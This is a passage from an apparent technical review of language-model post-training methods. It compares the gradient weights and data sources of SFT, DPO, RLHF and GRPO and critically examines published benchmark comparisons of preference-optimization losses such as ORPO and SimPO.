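The update makes a response more likely if its weight $w$ is positive and less likely if $w$ is negative. Methods differ in how they set $w$ and in where the responses come from. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, set out an early version of this template.

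| Method | Source of the responses | Weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | 1 |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) | The model before this training | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| Online RFT | The current policy | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| DPO | A fixed set of pairs | $\beta\sigma(-m)$ for the preferred response, $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ for the rejected one |
| RLHF | The current policy | $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ |
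| GRPO | The current policy, in groups | Reward relative to the rest of the group |

DPO's weights come from differentiating its loss. Any other loss $f(m)$, where $m$ is the margin in implicit reward, gives weights of $-\beta f'(m)$ and $\beta f'(m)$, so switching from DPO to IPO changes only the weights.

The source matters just as much. Suppose every response has a weight of 1. If people wrote the responses, this is SFT, and the model learns to imitate them. If the current policy generated them, the expected update is zero, because probabilities always sum to 1:

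$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) derives the weight for RLHF from the RLHF objective as the reward minus the implicit reward. At the optimum $\pi^*$, the two differ only by a constant for each prompt, so the expected update is zero and training stops there.

We learn very little about a method from the fact that it fits the template. By the chain rule, any loss computed from the log-probabilities of responses has a gradient of this form, even a loss designed to make the model worse. The template is still useful because it separates two choices that usually share one name, so an experimenter can change one and hold the other fixed.

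### How GRPO sets its weights

PPO usually trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward a response will get, and bases the weight on how far the actual reward exceeds the prediction. GRPO drops the critic and uses each response's reward, normalized within its group, as the weight:

$$w_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Suppose a model answers a maths question four times and only one answer is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer gets a weight of $0.75/0.43=1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.43=-0.58$.

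| Correct answers out of four | Weight of each correct answer | Weight of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

GRPO gives a rare correct answer a large weight. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, in which a single correct answer would have a weight of 7.9. A group that is all correct or all wrong contributes nothing. GRPO also clips the probability ratio ρ, as PPO does, and adds a KL penalty.

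*DeepSeekMath* tests the effect of changing only the data source. RFT and online RFT both train on correct answers with a weight of 1, but online RFT samples them from the current policy instead of the starting model. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the two did about equally well early in training, when the current policy was still close to the starting model, and online RFT was clearly ahead later. GRPO did better still, but that comparison is less clean because GRPO took its rewards from a trained reward model, while online RFT used a rule that checks the answer.

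GRPO training made the 7-billion-parameter model's majority vote over several answers more accurate, but did not raise the chance that at least one of them was correct. This fits the weights in the update, since GRPO can only reinforce a correct answer that the model already produces.

### Supervised and reinforcement learning as one objective

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, divide the update into four parts:

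$$\text{mask}\times\frac{1}{q}\times\hat A\times\nabla\pi.$$

The mask switches off updates that look unstable, as PPO's clipping does. $\hat A$ is the advantage, a measure of how good the response was. The denominator $q$ is a probability that differs between methods. The paper calls $q$ the reference policy, but it isn't the policy in the KL penalty. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\nabla\log\pi$, the weight in the earlier template equals the mask times $\hat A\,\pi/q$.

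SFT sets the denominator $q$ to the model's current probability for each token, so every token in a demonstration has a weight of 1. Some methods that apply reinforcement learning to offline data set $q$ to 1 because the probabilities under which the data was generated are unknown. A token the model gives a probability of 1% then has a weight of 0.01, and one at 90% has a weight of 0.9, so the model learns least from the least likely tokens. Lv and colleagues concede that neither choice is fully justified in theory, because real datasets cover too few of the possible responses.

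They also derive reinforcement learning and SFT from one objective, the expected reward minus μ times the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the policy. Its gradient is a reinforcement learning term plus μ times an SFT term. They conclude that the two can train a model jointly "without intrinsic conflict".

Two objectives can be added together even when they conflict, so a combined formula doesn't show that they agree. Suppose 80% of demonstrations answer A, while the reward is 1 for B and 0 for A. SFT alone trains the policy to answer A 80% of the time, and reinforcement learning alone trains it to answer B every time. With μ at 1, the combined objective is highest when the policy answers A 55% of the time. This is a compromise between the two results, and the choice of μ determines where it falls.

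Their practical method, HPT, is more convincing. It samples eight answers to each question and, for the Qwen models they tested, uses SFT on a demonstration if all eight are wrong and reinforcement learning otherwise. On six maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 44.5 after SFT, 43.1 after GRPO, 46.5 after SFT followed by GRPO, and 52.7 after HPT. This may work because GRPO's weights are all zero when every answer is wrong, so the demonstration supplies the missing training signal. The common objective doesn't predict that switching between SFT and reinforcement learning would beat a fixed mixture of the two.

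### Is GRPO secretly DPO?

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO is "secretly DPO". They consider answers that are either right or wrong, and leave out the KL penalty. If a group of $K$ has $m$ correct and $n$ wrong answers, GRPO's weights are $\sqrt{n/m}$ and $-\sqrt{m/n}$. Before clipping, the average update is

$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\big(\bar g_{\text{correct}}-\bar g_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

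where each $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the answers of that kind. GRPO thus contrasts good answers with bad ones, as DPO does. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites the same objective as a sum over every pair of a correct and a wrong answer. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, likewise argue that the two methods push a pair in the same direction.

The resemblance is closest in groups of two. If exactly one answer is correct, the weights are 1 and −1; otherwise, both are 0. If DPO trains on a pair with exactly one correct answer and uses the policy that generated the pair as the reference, the margin starts at 0 and DPO's weights are $\beta/2$ and $-\beta/2$. For answers of equal length, the first steps of the two methods therefore differ only by a scale factor.

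After that step, DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows, while GRPO's effective weight is proportional to the ratio ρ until clipping sets it to zero. GRPO also divides each answer's gradient by the answer's number of tokens, which standard DPO doesn't do. If the correct answer has 100 tokens and the wrong one 400, GRPO weights each token of the correct answer four times as heavily as each token of the wrong one, while DPO weights all tokens equally.

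Wu and colleagues prove that GRPO and DPO both belong to a broad class of contrastive losses, whose gradients make good responses more likely and bad ones less likely, with coefficients that vary by method. SimPO belongs to that class too, so the proof links GRPO to SimPO as much as to DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* goes further and writes two-sample GRPO as approximately DPO's logistic loss, which is accurate only near the policy that generated the answers.

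Gaikwad reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, based on a property that the formula from Wu and colleagues also has. The margin between two responses depends on the other responses in the group, which can't happen in DPO. In Gaikwad's Opal witness, the margin falls from 2 to about 0.9 when two more responses join the group. In the formula from Wu and colleagues, the gap between the weights of a correct and a wrong answer is $K/\sqrt{mn}$, which is 2 in a group of two and 2.31 in a group of four with one correct answer.

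The two papers therefore agree on the mathematics but use "same" differently. Wu and colleagues mean that the gradients share a general form. Gaikwad requires the same expression, with a weight that no response outside the pair can affect. If the group size is always two, there are none, so Gaikwad's counterexample can't arise. Neither result shows that GRPO and DPO have the same optimum, because the optimum also depends on the source of the responses and on the KL penalty.

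### What a group of two leaves out

Group size changes the average size of the update, according to Wu and colleagues' own calculation, although they claim that it affects only the noise in the estimate. Let $p$ be the chance that the model answers a question correctly. In a group of two, a correct answer has a weight of 1 if its partner is wrong, so its average weight is $1-p$. In a very large group, its weight is $(1-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Compared with a group of two, the large group makes the update 2 times as large for a question the model gets right half the time, and about 10 times as large for one it gets right 1% of the time.

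Because this factor varies by question, changing the learning rate can't remove it. Ignoring clipping and length, two-sample GRPO increases the average of $p$, while large-group GRPO increases the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Raising one question from 50% to 55% increases the two-sample objective more than raising another from 1% to 5%. In the large-group objective, the improvement on the hard question counts two and a half times as much as the other. A model that could master every question would reach the same result with either objective, but one with limited capacity might not. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the extra emphasis helps.

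They trained models on maths problems with groups of 2 and 16, and the difference in scores was usually small. Groups of 2 kept 98.1% of the average score of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the samples and 21% of the training time. For example, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 31.8 on MATH-500 before training, 69.3 after training with groups of 2, and 70.2 with groups of 16. Some gaps were larger. On AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.8 with groups of 2 and 69.7 with groups of 16.

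The proposed explanation for the success of small groups is that contrasting a correct answer with a wrong one reduces noise in the gradient. Both answers come from the same model and prompt, so their gradients share much of their noise, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared part. If the correlation between the gradients is 0.8, the best possible subtraction leaves 36% of the variance. This is a good reason to try small groups, but it isn't evidence that GRPO and DPO produce the same models, because the main experiments compare group sizes and include no model trained with DPO.

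### Why on-policy sampling should not help

GRPO and PPO use most of their computation to generate new responses. In preference training, it is surprisingly hard to explain why this should improve the result. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, two-stage RLHF reaches the same policy as offline maximum likelihood, the kind of training used in DPO.

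Both methods fit the same set of reward functions to the same data with the same loss, as in Shi and colleagues' result for matching model classes.

The theorem assumes that the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, that optimization is exact, and that the policy class contains the best policy. It makes no assumption about the amount or coverage of the data, whereas Shi and colleagues assumed unlimited data.

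An argument from information theory supports the same conclusion. A reward model is computed from people's labels, so nothing computed from it can contain more information about their preferences than the labels do. In the main experiment by Swamy and colleagues, about 93,000 prompts with 25 samples each give 2.3 million scored summaries, but no additional human judgements. In principle, one could compute the optimal policy from the reward model without drawing any samples.

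This argument doesn't cover GRPO with an answer checker. There, each check gives the learner a new fact about whether a response is correct.

### Why it helps anyway

To test the theory, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO for both offline and online training, so that a difference between DPO and PPO couldn't affect the result. The offline version trained on the human preference pairs. For the online version, they trained a reward model on those pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the starting policy, and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They sampled only once, so "online" here means a single batch.

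With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant with smaller fractions of the training data. Running the online procedure on a model already trained with offline DPO improved it further, without new human labels. At least one of the theorem's assumptions must therefore fail in practice. Swamy and colleagues examined five explanations before proposing their own.

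| Proposed explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A policy's own samples are inherently more useful | The information argument | No clear mechanism, since the labels come from a reward model trained on the old data |
| Offline training fails to keep the policy near the reference | Used the same regularizer in both versions | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make optimization easier | Nearly tripled the number of online prompts | Almost no improvement |
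| Reward models make better use of varied data | Trained everything on pairs from the SFT model alone | Online training still improved the offline DPO model |
| Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses | Compared scoring heads with implicit rewards | Scoring heads did better, but on familiar data too, which still needed explaining |

They don't claim to have ruled these out, only to have shown that none is the whole story.

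"All Roads Lead to Likelihood" attributes reinforcement learning's advantage over offline training to the generation–verification gap. If judging a summary takes a simpler function than writing one, and networks learn simple functions from less data, a reward model will need less data than a policy to become accurate. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline training searches all policies. In a supporting experiment, a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as a reward model the same size as the policy.

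If this explanation is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Two experiments tested this. The first limited summaries to two words, which made the policy's task simpler, and online training raised the win rate by at most about 1 point. The second replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. Judging then requires knowing that human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training gave no improvement in this experiment.

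Both predictions came true, but the ROUGE-L result has a simpler explanation. A reward model without access to the human summary can only estimate what it contains, so its scores may have been inaccurate, and training on inaccurate scores doesn't help under any theory. The two-word test is better evidence, though it also changed the data and reduced how much better one summary could be than another.

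In Razin and colleagues' experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, an implicit reward was accurate even though the model had not learned to generate the cycles. This result is hard to reconcile with Swamy and colleagues' view that implicit rewards are less accurate because learning to generate is difficult. The gap between generating and judging may still explain why the final policies differ, even if it does not explain why scoring heads rank responses better.

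### Does the gain come from the loss or the data?

Most of the performance difference between these methods seems to come from the data. Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss both offline and online, and the online version scored 10 to 12 points higher. Online RFT also beat RFT, although both give responses the same weights in the update. When Tang and colleagues trained on one dataset with six different losses, all six reached a similar peak.

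Swamy and colleagues write that only the training data changed in their comparison, but for online DPO they also multiplied the logits by 10 to match their low sampling temperature. This enlarges the differences in log-probability that enter the loss. The scaling can't fully explain the gain, because the gain disappeared for two-word summaries and for ROUGE-L.

One of their experiments separates the effect of where the responses come from from the effect of using a reward model. The human preference pairs came from many different policies. When they instead built the offline dataset from the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners, offline DPO did about as well as online DPO started from the same SFT model. The generation–verification explanation doesn't easily explain this, since offline DPO still had to search all policies. Better labels from GPT-4o could have made up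 for that, but the result fits the simpler view that the original pairs were too unlike the policy's own responses.

The labels on new responses also matter. Lin and colleagues' model gained more from its own responses when a scoring head, rather than the implicit reward, chose the training pairs. When Shi and colleagues compared RLHF with online DPO, either method could outperform the other, even though both had on-policy data.

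On-policy data can also work less well than offline data that contain something the model lacks. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, SFT on demonstrations scored slightly higher than GRPO on maths for two Qwen models (44.5 against 43.1, and 36.9 against 34.0), but GRPO scored higher for Llama-3.1-8B (9.6 against 5.9). Models whose training included SFT were also more likely to solve a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. On two benchmarks outside maths, however, the larger Qwen model averaged 58.8 after GRPO and 46.4 after SFT. These runs differ in both weight and source, so comparing them doesn't separate the two effects.

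In recent work, a method's name is a less reliable guide to the data it uses. Truong and colleagues apply a DPO-style loss to tasks that take many steps and tool calls. They sample a few attempts from the current policy and pair the best with the worst. They report better results than GRPO-based training on four benchmarks, but they also add comparisons between individual steps and a correction for unbalanced data, so the gain isn't due to the loss alone.

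REINFORCE is the basic reinforcement learning method that weights each response by its reward. Yao et al. (2026), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, derive its group-relative version without assuming that the current policy generated the responses. This version can therefore learn from older or external data, provided the developer limits the size of the updates and chooses the mix of data deliberately.

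## Comparisons of methods under one training protocol

To find out what a loss contributes, an experimenter has to train every method on the same data and from the same starting model. Settings such as β and the learning rate are harder to handle. The experimenter can give all methods identical settings, or tune each method a similar amount and compare the best results. Tang and colleagues found that the best β varies by loss, so identical settings favour the losses they happen to suit. Two recent comparisons took different options, which explains a good part of their disagreement.

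### Moving ORPO and ASFT into two stages

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method separately. They compared eight losses, all trained offline on the same preference pairs after a separate SFT stage. Six of the losses already worked this way. The other two, ORPO and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), originally combine SFT and preference training in a single stage. Let $p(y)$ be the average probability per token of a response and $o(y)=\log\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$ its log-odds. The original losses are

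$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\big(o(y_w)-o(y_l)\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}}=-\log p(y_w)-\lambda\big[\log\sigma(o(y_w))+\log\sigma(-o(y_l))\big],$$

where λ sets the weight of the preference term. Since $\sigma(o(y))=p(y)$, ASFT's preference term equals $-\log p(y_w)-\log(1-p(y_l))$, which contains the SFT loss a second time. Gorbatovski and colleagues rewrite ORPO's preference term so that $-\log p(y_w)$ appears there too, and suggest that the explicit SFT term may be redundant in both methods.

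The argument works for ASFT but not for ORPO. ORPO's preference term depends only on the gap between the two log-odds, so it is 0.69 whether $p$ is 0.5 for both responses or 0.1 for both. ASFT's term rises from 1.39 to 2.41 when $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 for both. Rewriting ORPO produces an additional term that cancels the pressure to keep the preferred response likely.

Their experiment was more informative than this argument. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in three ways and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

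| Training | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, from the base model | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| After SFT, with the SFT term kept | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| After SFT, with the preference term only | 24.1% | 16.4% |

SFT alone scored 6.7%, and DPO after SFT scored 23.4%. The gain came from dropping the SFT term during preference training, and adding an SFT stage did not help by itself.

The one-stage baseline may have been too weak, though, because ORPO's best learning rate and λ in that set-up were both the largest values on the grid. A larger λ reduces the relative weight of the SFT term, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap.

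Gorbatovski and colleagues then multiplied the log-odds by a coefficient β. Setting β to 1 recovers the earlier version. Tuning β added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT on AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B model. On summarization with a 3B model, it added 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT.

### Results for eight methods

The experiments tested each loss with at least six values of β and usually three or four learning rates, and took about 651 GPU-days in total. On the 8B model, the best β ranged from 0.0003 for two of the losses to 1 for SimPO, so no single value could have given a fair comparison of all eight.

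Four of the losses are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four are pointwise, with separate terms for raising the preferred response's score and lowering the rejected one's.

| Loss | Type | Summaries, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Maths, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
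| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO, modified | Pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT, modified | Pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

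The maths column is an average over six benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B, and the other columns are win rates with Llama models. On summarization, seven of the eight methods exceed 90%, which leaves little room for differences. On the 8B model, every pairwise loss beats every pointwise one, by 5.1 points on average on AlpacaEval 2. The same separation appears with Mistral 7B. On maths, the average gap is only 1.5 points with the 14B model, and with the 7B one the two groups overlap.

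Gorbatovski and colleagues report p = 0.014 for the difference between the groups on the 8B model. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, and the actual division gave the largest difference, so p is 1/70, the smallest value the test can return. The p-value would be the same if every pairwise loss had won by a hundredth of a point, so it is evidence that the groups separate but not that the gap is large. Four measures from three benchmarks gave this value, but they are not independent confirmations because they were all taken on the same eight models.

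Comparisons that keep the score fixed are more convincing, because the eight methods differ in other ways too. ORPO and ASFT both use log-odds, and ORPO leads by 7.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. Gorbatovski and colleagues also built a pairwise and a pointwise loss from the score used in another method, AlphaPO. With the 14B model, the pairwise loss averaged 31.6 on maths and the pointwise loss averaged 29.2. When they used the forward-KL score from f-DPO instead, the averages were 28.4 and 27.5.

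Choosing the best of many runs by their scores on a benchmark, then reporting that best score, inflates the results, especially for losses with more runs. This can't explain the pairwise advantage, because on the 8B model the grid for SimPO, a pairwise loss, had 7 configurations, while the grid for NCA, a pointwise loss, had 36. The inflation does make the ranking within the pairwise group unreliable. ORPO has the highest AlpacaEval 2 score, but its three best configurations average 25.7%, below DPO's 26.2%.

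### Prompt-level bias as an explanation

Suppose a model scores the preferred response to a prompt at 3 and the rejected one at 2. A pairwise logistic loss is 0.31 and doesn't change if both scores fall by 2.5, but a pointwise loss of the form $\log(1+e^{-s_w})+\log(1+e^{s_l})$ falls from 2.18 to 0.95. The pointwise loss therefore rewards shifting a prompt's average score even when the ranking is already right.

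Gorbatovski and colleagues call this average the prompt's bias, and suggest that pointwise losses use some of the network's capacity to remove it. A network with little capacity can't remove much bias, so both kinds of loss do about equally well. A network with plenty of capacity can remove the bias and still learn the ranking. Pointwise losses should therefore fall behind only at intermediate capacity.

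A toy experiment supports this account. Each prompt was a number with two numerical responses, and the researchers raised both responses' scores by 0.9 for half of the prompts. They trained networks with 1 to 8 hidden units, using 1,000 random seeds per configuration. Without the added bias, all losses were equally accurate. With it, pointwise losses reduced the bias more than pairwise losses did, but were clearly less accurate when the network had three hidden units. With more than four hidden units, the losses were similarly accurate. In the 8B models, too, more of the variation in scores remained between prompts after pairwise training than after pointwise training.

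The account is less well tested on language models because nobody measured capacity or difficulty independently. Gorbatovski and colleagues classify summarization with a 3B model as easy, chat with the same model as hard, and chat with an 8B model as intermediate. These labels match where the gap appeared. A stronger test would be to predict the model size at which the gap closes before training a model of that size.

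The indifference that helps pairwise losses here also has a cost, because it allows likelihood displacement.

### Is ORPO with β still ORPO?

According to *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024), ORPO's SFT term replaces the reference policy. This term keeps the policy close to the data and stops training from moving probability away from the responses in the dataset. The modified loss has neither an SFT term nor a reference policy, so only the SFT starting point, the small learning rate and β limit how far the policy moves.

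The modified method keeps ORPO's score but drops its safeguard and its single stage. These changes don't matter for testing whether log-odds make a good score, and they remove a handicap. For a developer who chose ORPO to train in one stage, the relevant figure is 14.8% rather than 24.1%.

The modification also made ORPO more like SimPO. Both now start from an SFT model and have no reference policy, and Zhao and colleagues had already found that the two methods' preference terms are similar. The near-tie between ORPO and SimPO on the 8B model is therefore partly a result of the protocol.

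### Many algorithms with shared settings

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) used the same learning rate for every method in its main comparison and the same β for all the preference losses. Li's software implements 51 algorithms, and Li tested about two dozen of them, including DPO and 19 of its variants, in roughly 240 training runs. The runs took about 235 GPU-hours, while Gorbatovski and colleagues used more than 60 times as many, although on slower chips.

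The main benchmark is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with 1,319 test questions. Li started from Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. These are the percentages of correct answers for SFT and the offline preference methods:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B, strict format | 7B, flexible format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
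| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

In the strict column, SimPO ranks last of the five methods at 1.5B parameters and first at 7B. Li calls this a complete ranking inversion driven by scale and recommends SimPO for models of 7B and above.

The last column undermines that recommendation. Strict scoring counts an answer only if it appears in the prescribed form, while flexible scoring looks for the number anywhere. Under flexible scoring, DPO is first at 7B and SimPO is fourth. Li reads SimPO's strict score as a sign of excellent formatting, but that score is higher than SimPO's flexible score, which is odd. One possible cause is that the model keeps writing after its answer and the flexible scorer picks up a later number.

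Format affects scores even more at 3B, where the untrained model gets 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring. In Li's original run, SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%, so it is hard to say that the model improved at mathematics. Li attributes the jump in scores between 3B and 7B to scale, but much of it also reflects better adherence to the format.

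The 7B results come from what is in effect one run per method. Li used two seeds, but a software fault gave every seed the same data order, so the repeated runs were identical. Li found and disclosed the fault, then repeated experiments with it fixed at 1.5B and 3B, but not at 7B. SimPO's strict lead over DPO at 7B amounts to 26 questions.

The 7B results are also harder to compare because Li trained at that size with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, while the smaller models in the table had full fine-tuning. Li argues that LoRA doesn't explain the inversion, because it made little difference at 3B. But the 3B LoRA scores for SFT and SimPO, 18.04% and 6.90%, exactly match the original full fine-tuning scores. That is a surprising coincidence for two different training methods, and it needs checking before anyone relies much on the comparison.

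### SimPO's setting and the twenty variants

SimPO multiplies each response's average log-probability per token by β before applying the margin γ, so the preferred response's average has to exceed the rejected one's by γ/β. Gorbatovski and colleagues report that SimPO's developers recommend a γ/β ratio of 0.5, at which the preferred response's typical token is about 1.6 times as likely as the rejected one's. Li's appendix lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, a ratio of 5, at which it is about 148 times as likely.

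The difference shows in the weight that training gives to a pair:

| Lead per token (difference in log-probability) | Weight with β = 1, γ = 0.5 | Weight with β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

With Li's setting, the loss pushes almost as hard on pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin as it does on other pairs. Gorbatovski and colleagues also tuned methods on maths with Qwen2.5-7B. The best β was 0.1 for DPO and 20 for SimPO, the largest value they tried. The data and starting models were different, but Li's shared β seems to have suited DPO and been far too low for SimPO. SimPO's poor results at small scale are therefore weak evidence about the method.

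Li's other main result is that no DPO variant significantly outperformed DPO. Li ran each variant five times at 1.5B parameters. DPO averaged 49.8%, ORPO was highest at 53.9%, and SimPO was lowest at 38.2%. Because there were 19 comparisons with DPO, Li required p < 0.0026. ORPO's improvement over DPO missed that threshold (p = 0.013), and the only significant difference was that SimPO did worse than DPO.

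Failing to find a difference is informative only if the test could have found one. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point. By a standard power calculation at this threshold, an 80% chance requires a difference of more than three standard deviations, or about 7 points with DPO's spread. The test would usually miss a real improvement of 4 points. The spread itself is also puzzling, because Li reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical losses for all five seeds, yet every variant's accuracy varies.

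Training on school maths had little effect on other tasks, whichever method Li used. At 1.5B parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.5 apart on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems. The gap between trained models was also 0.5 points on three tests of general reasoning. The sampling error of one MATH score is about 0.6 points, so the order of the methods on MATH is not meaningful.

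In Li's comparison, a version of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5B parameters. This result doesn't contradict the equivalence that Wu and colleagues proved, although Li says it partly does. The equivalence concerns the form of the gradients, and methods that are the same in that sense can still train on different data. Here GRPO trained on its own fresh samples, while DPO used fixed pairs.

### ORPO and SimPO, equivalent or 15 points apart

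Gaikwad's Opal procedure puts ORPO and SimPO in one equivalence class, but the two methods finished first and last in Li's experiment. Other comparisons give different results.

| Test | ORPO's SFT term | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Kept | 53.9% | 38.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Kept | 22.9% | 48.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.1 8B after SFT | Removed | 28.3% | 27.7% |

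The middle row comes from Zhao and colleagues and the last from Gorbatovski and colleagues. The two methods score about the same only where the experimenters removed ORPO's SFT term and kept SimPO's γ/β at the recommended value. Gaikwad describes ORPO only as a comparison of odds, without the SFT term, and describes SimPO without γ. So Li's 15.7-point gap shows that someone choosing between the published methods can't rely on Gaikwad's classification, but it doesn't refute the classification, which has other problems.

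The SFT term may also explain why ORPO does well in one row and badly in another. In Li's tests at 1.5B, plain SFT on correct solutions beat every offline preference method in the main comparison, so a loss that also trains the model to imitate good answers had an advantage. Zhao and colleagues started from a model that already had extensive instruction training, so the SFT term probably hurt more than it helped.

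### A wider benchmark on a small model

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tested 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs, using 2-billion-parameter Gemma models for all the policies. They tried three values for each of three settings per algorithm, so every method got a similar amount of tuning, but the search was coarse. The best learning rate was often the lowest tried, so even lower rates might have worked better.

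With a larger Gemma model as the judge, GRPO beat the SFT model on 75% of summaries and 68% of prompts from a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. DPO and REINFORCE with a baseline (an average reward subtracted to reduce noise) each won 69% on both. PPO won 58% and 59%, respectively. With 200 prompts per test, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, so GRPO's 6-point lead over DPO on summaries is not conclusive. Spangher and colleagues estimate that the judge was right only about 70% of the time. They list IPO among the consistently best methods, but it won 69% on one task and 51% on the other.

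The DPO in this benchmark differs from the DPO in other studies. It collected new preferences during training, and its best β was 0 on two of three tasks. In the standard loss, a β of 0 makes every margin 0, so the loss is log 2 for every policy and the model learns nothing. β must mean something else here, and the table of settings describes it as a weight for staying close to the SFT model. Results for "DPO with β = 0" therefore don't apply to the usual formula.

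### Taking the variants apart

Zhao and colleagues split methods into seven components and added these to DPO one at a time, rather than ranking whole methods. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three epochs and averaged the change in win rate over four versions of AlpacaEval 2 (two judges, each with and without length control).

| Component | Added to DPO | Added to DPO with length normalization |
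|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +1.76 | – |
| Mixed reference policy | +0.04 | +1.59 |
| Contextual scaling, which adjusts the margin for how predictable the responses are | +0.16 | +0.35 |
| Rejection sampling of the training responses | +0.09 | −0.93 |
| Required margin, as in SimPO | −0.74 | −0.51 |
| Squared loss, as in IPO | −1.21 | – |
| SFT term | – | −2.26 |

The mixed reference policy comes from a reinterpretation of SimPO. Since adding a required margin to DPO made it worse, Zhao and colleagues asked why a margin seems to help SimPO. They observed that subtracting a constant γ is the same as using a hypothetical reference policy that already favours the preferred response by a fixed amount per token in every pair. Using only that policy as the reference gives SimPO, using only the SFT model gives DPO with length normalization, and interpolating between the two did better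 than either.

Zhao and colleagues call the components mathematically orthogonal, since each can change in the formula without the others. They also found that a component's effect depends on which others are in use. Contextual scaling lowered DPO's length-controlled win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by 0.7 points, but raised it by 1.7 after length normalization and by 3.1 as the last step in building RainbowPO, their combined method. Changing the learning-rate warm-up, which isn't part of any loss, raised the win rate by 1.1 points.

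RainbowPO reached 51.7% on that version, compared with 48.4% for SimPO and 43.7% for DPO after further tuning. The standard errors are about 0.8 points for these length-controlled scores and 1.5 for the uncontrolled ones, so the total gain is reliable, but many entries in the table above are not.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, break the methods down differently. Their loss measures the distance between two gaps:

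$$\mathbb{D}\big[\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2)\;\big\|\;\eta\,(r^*(y_1)-r^*(y_2))\big].$$

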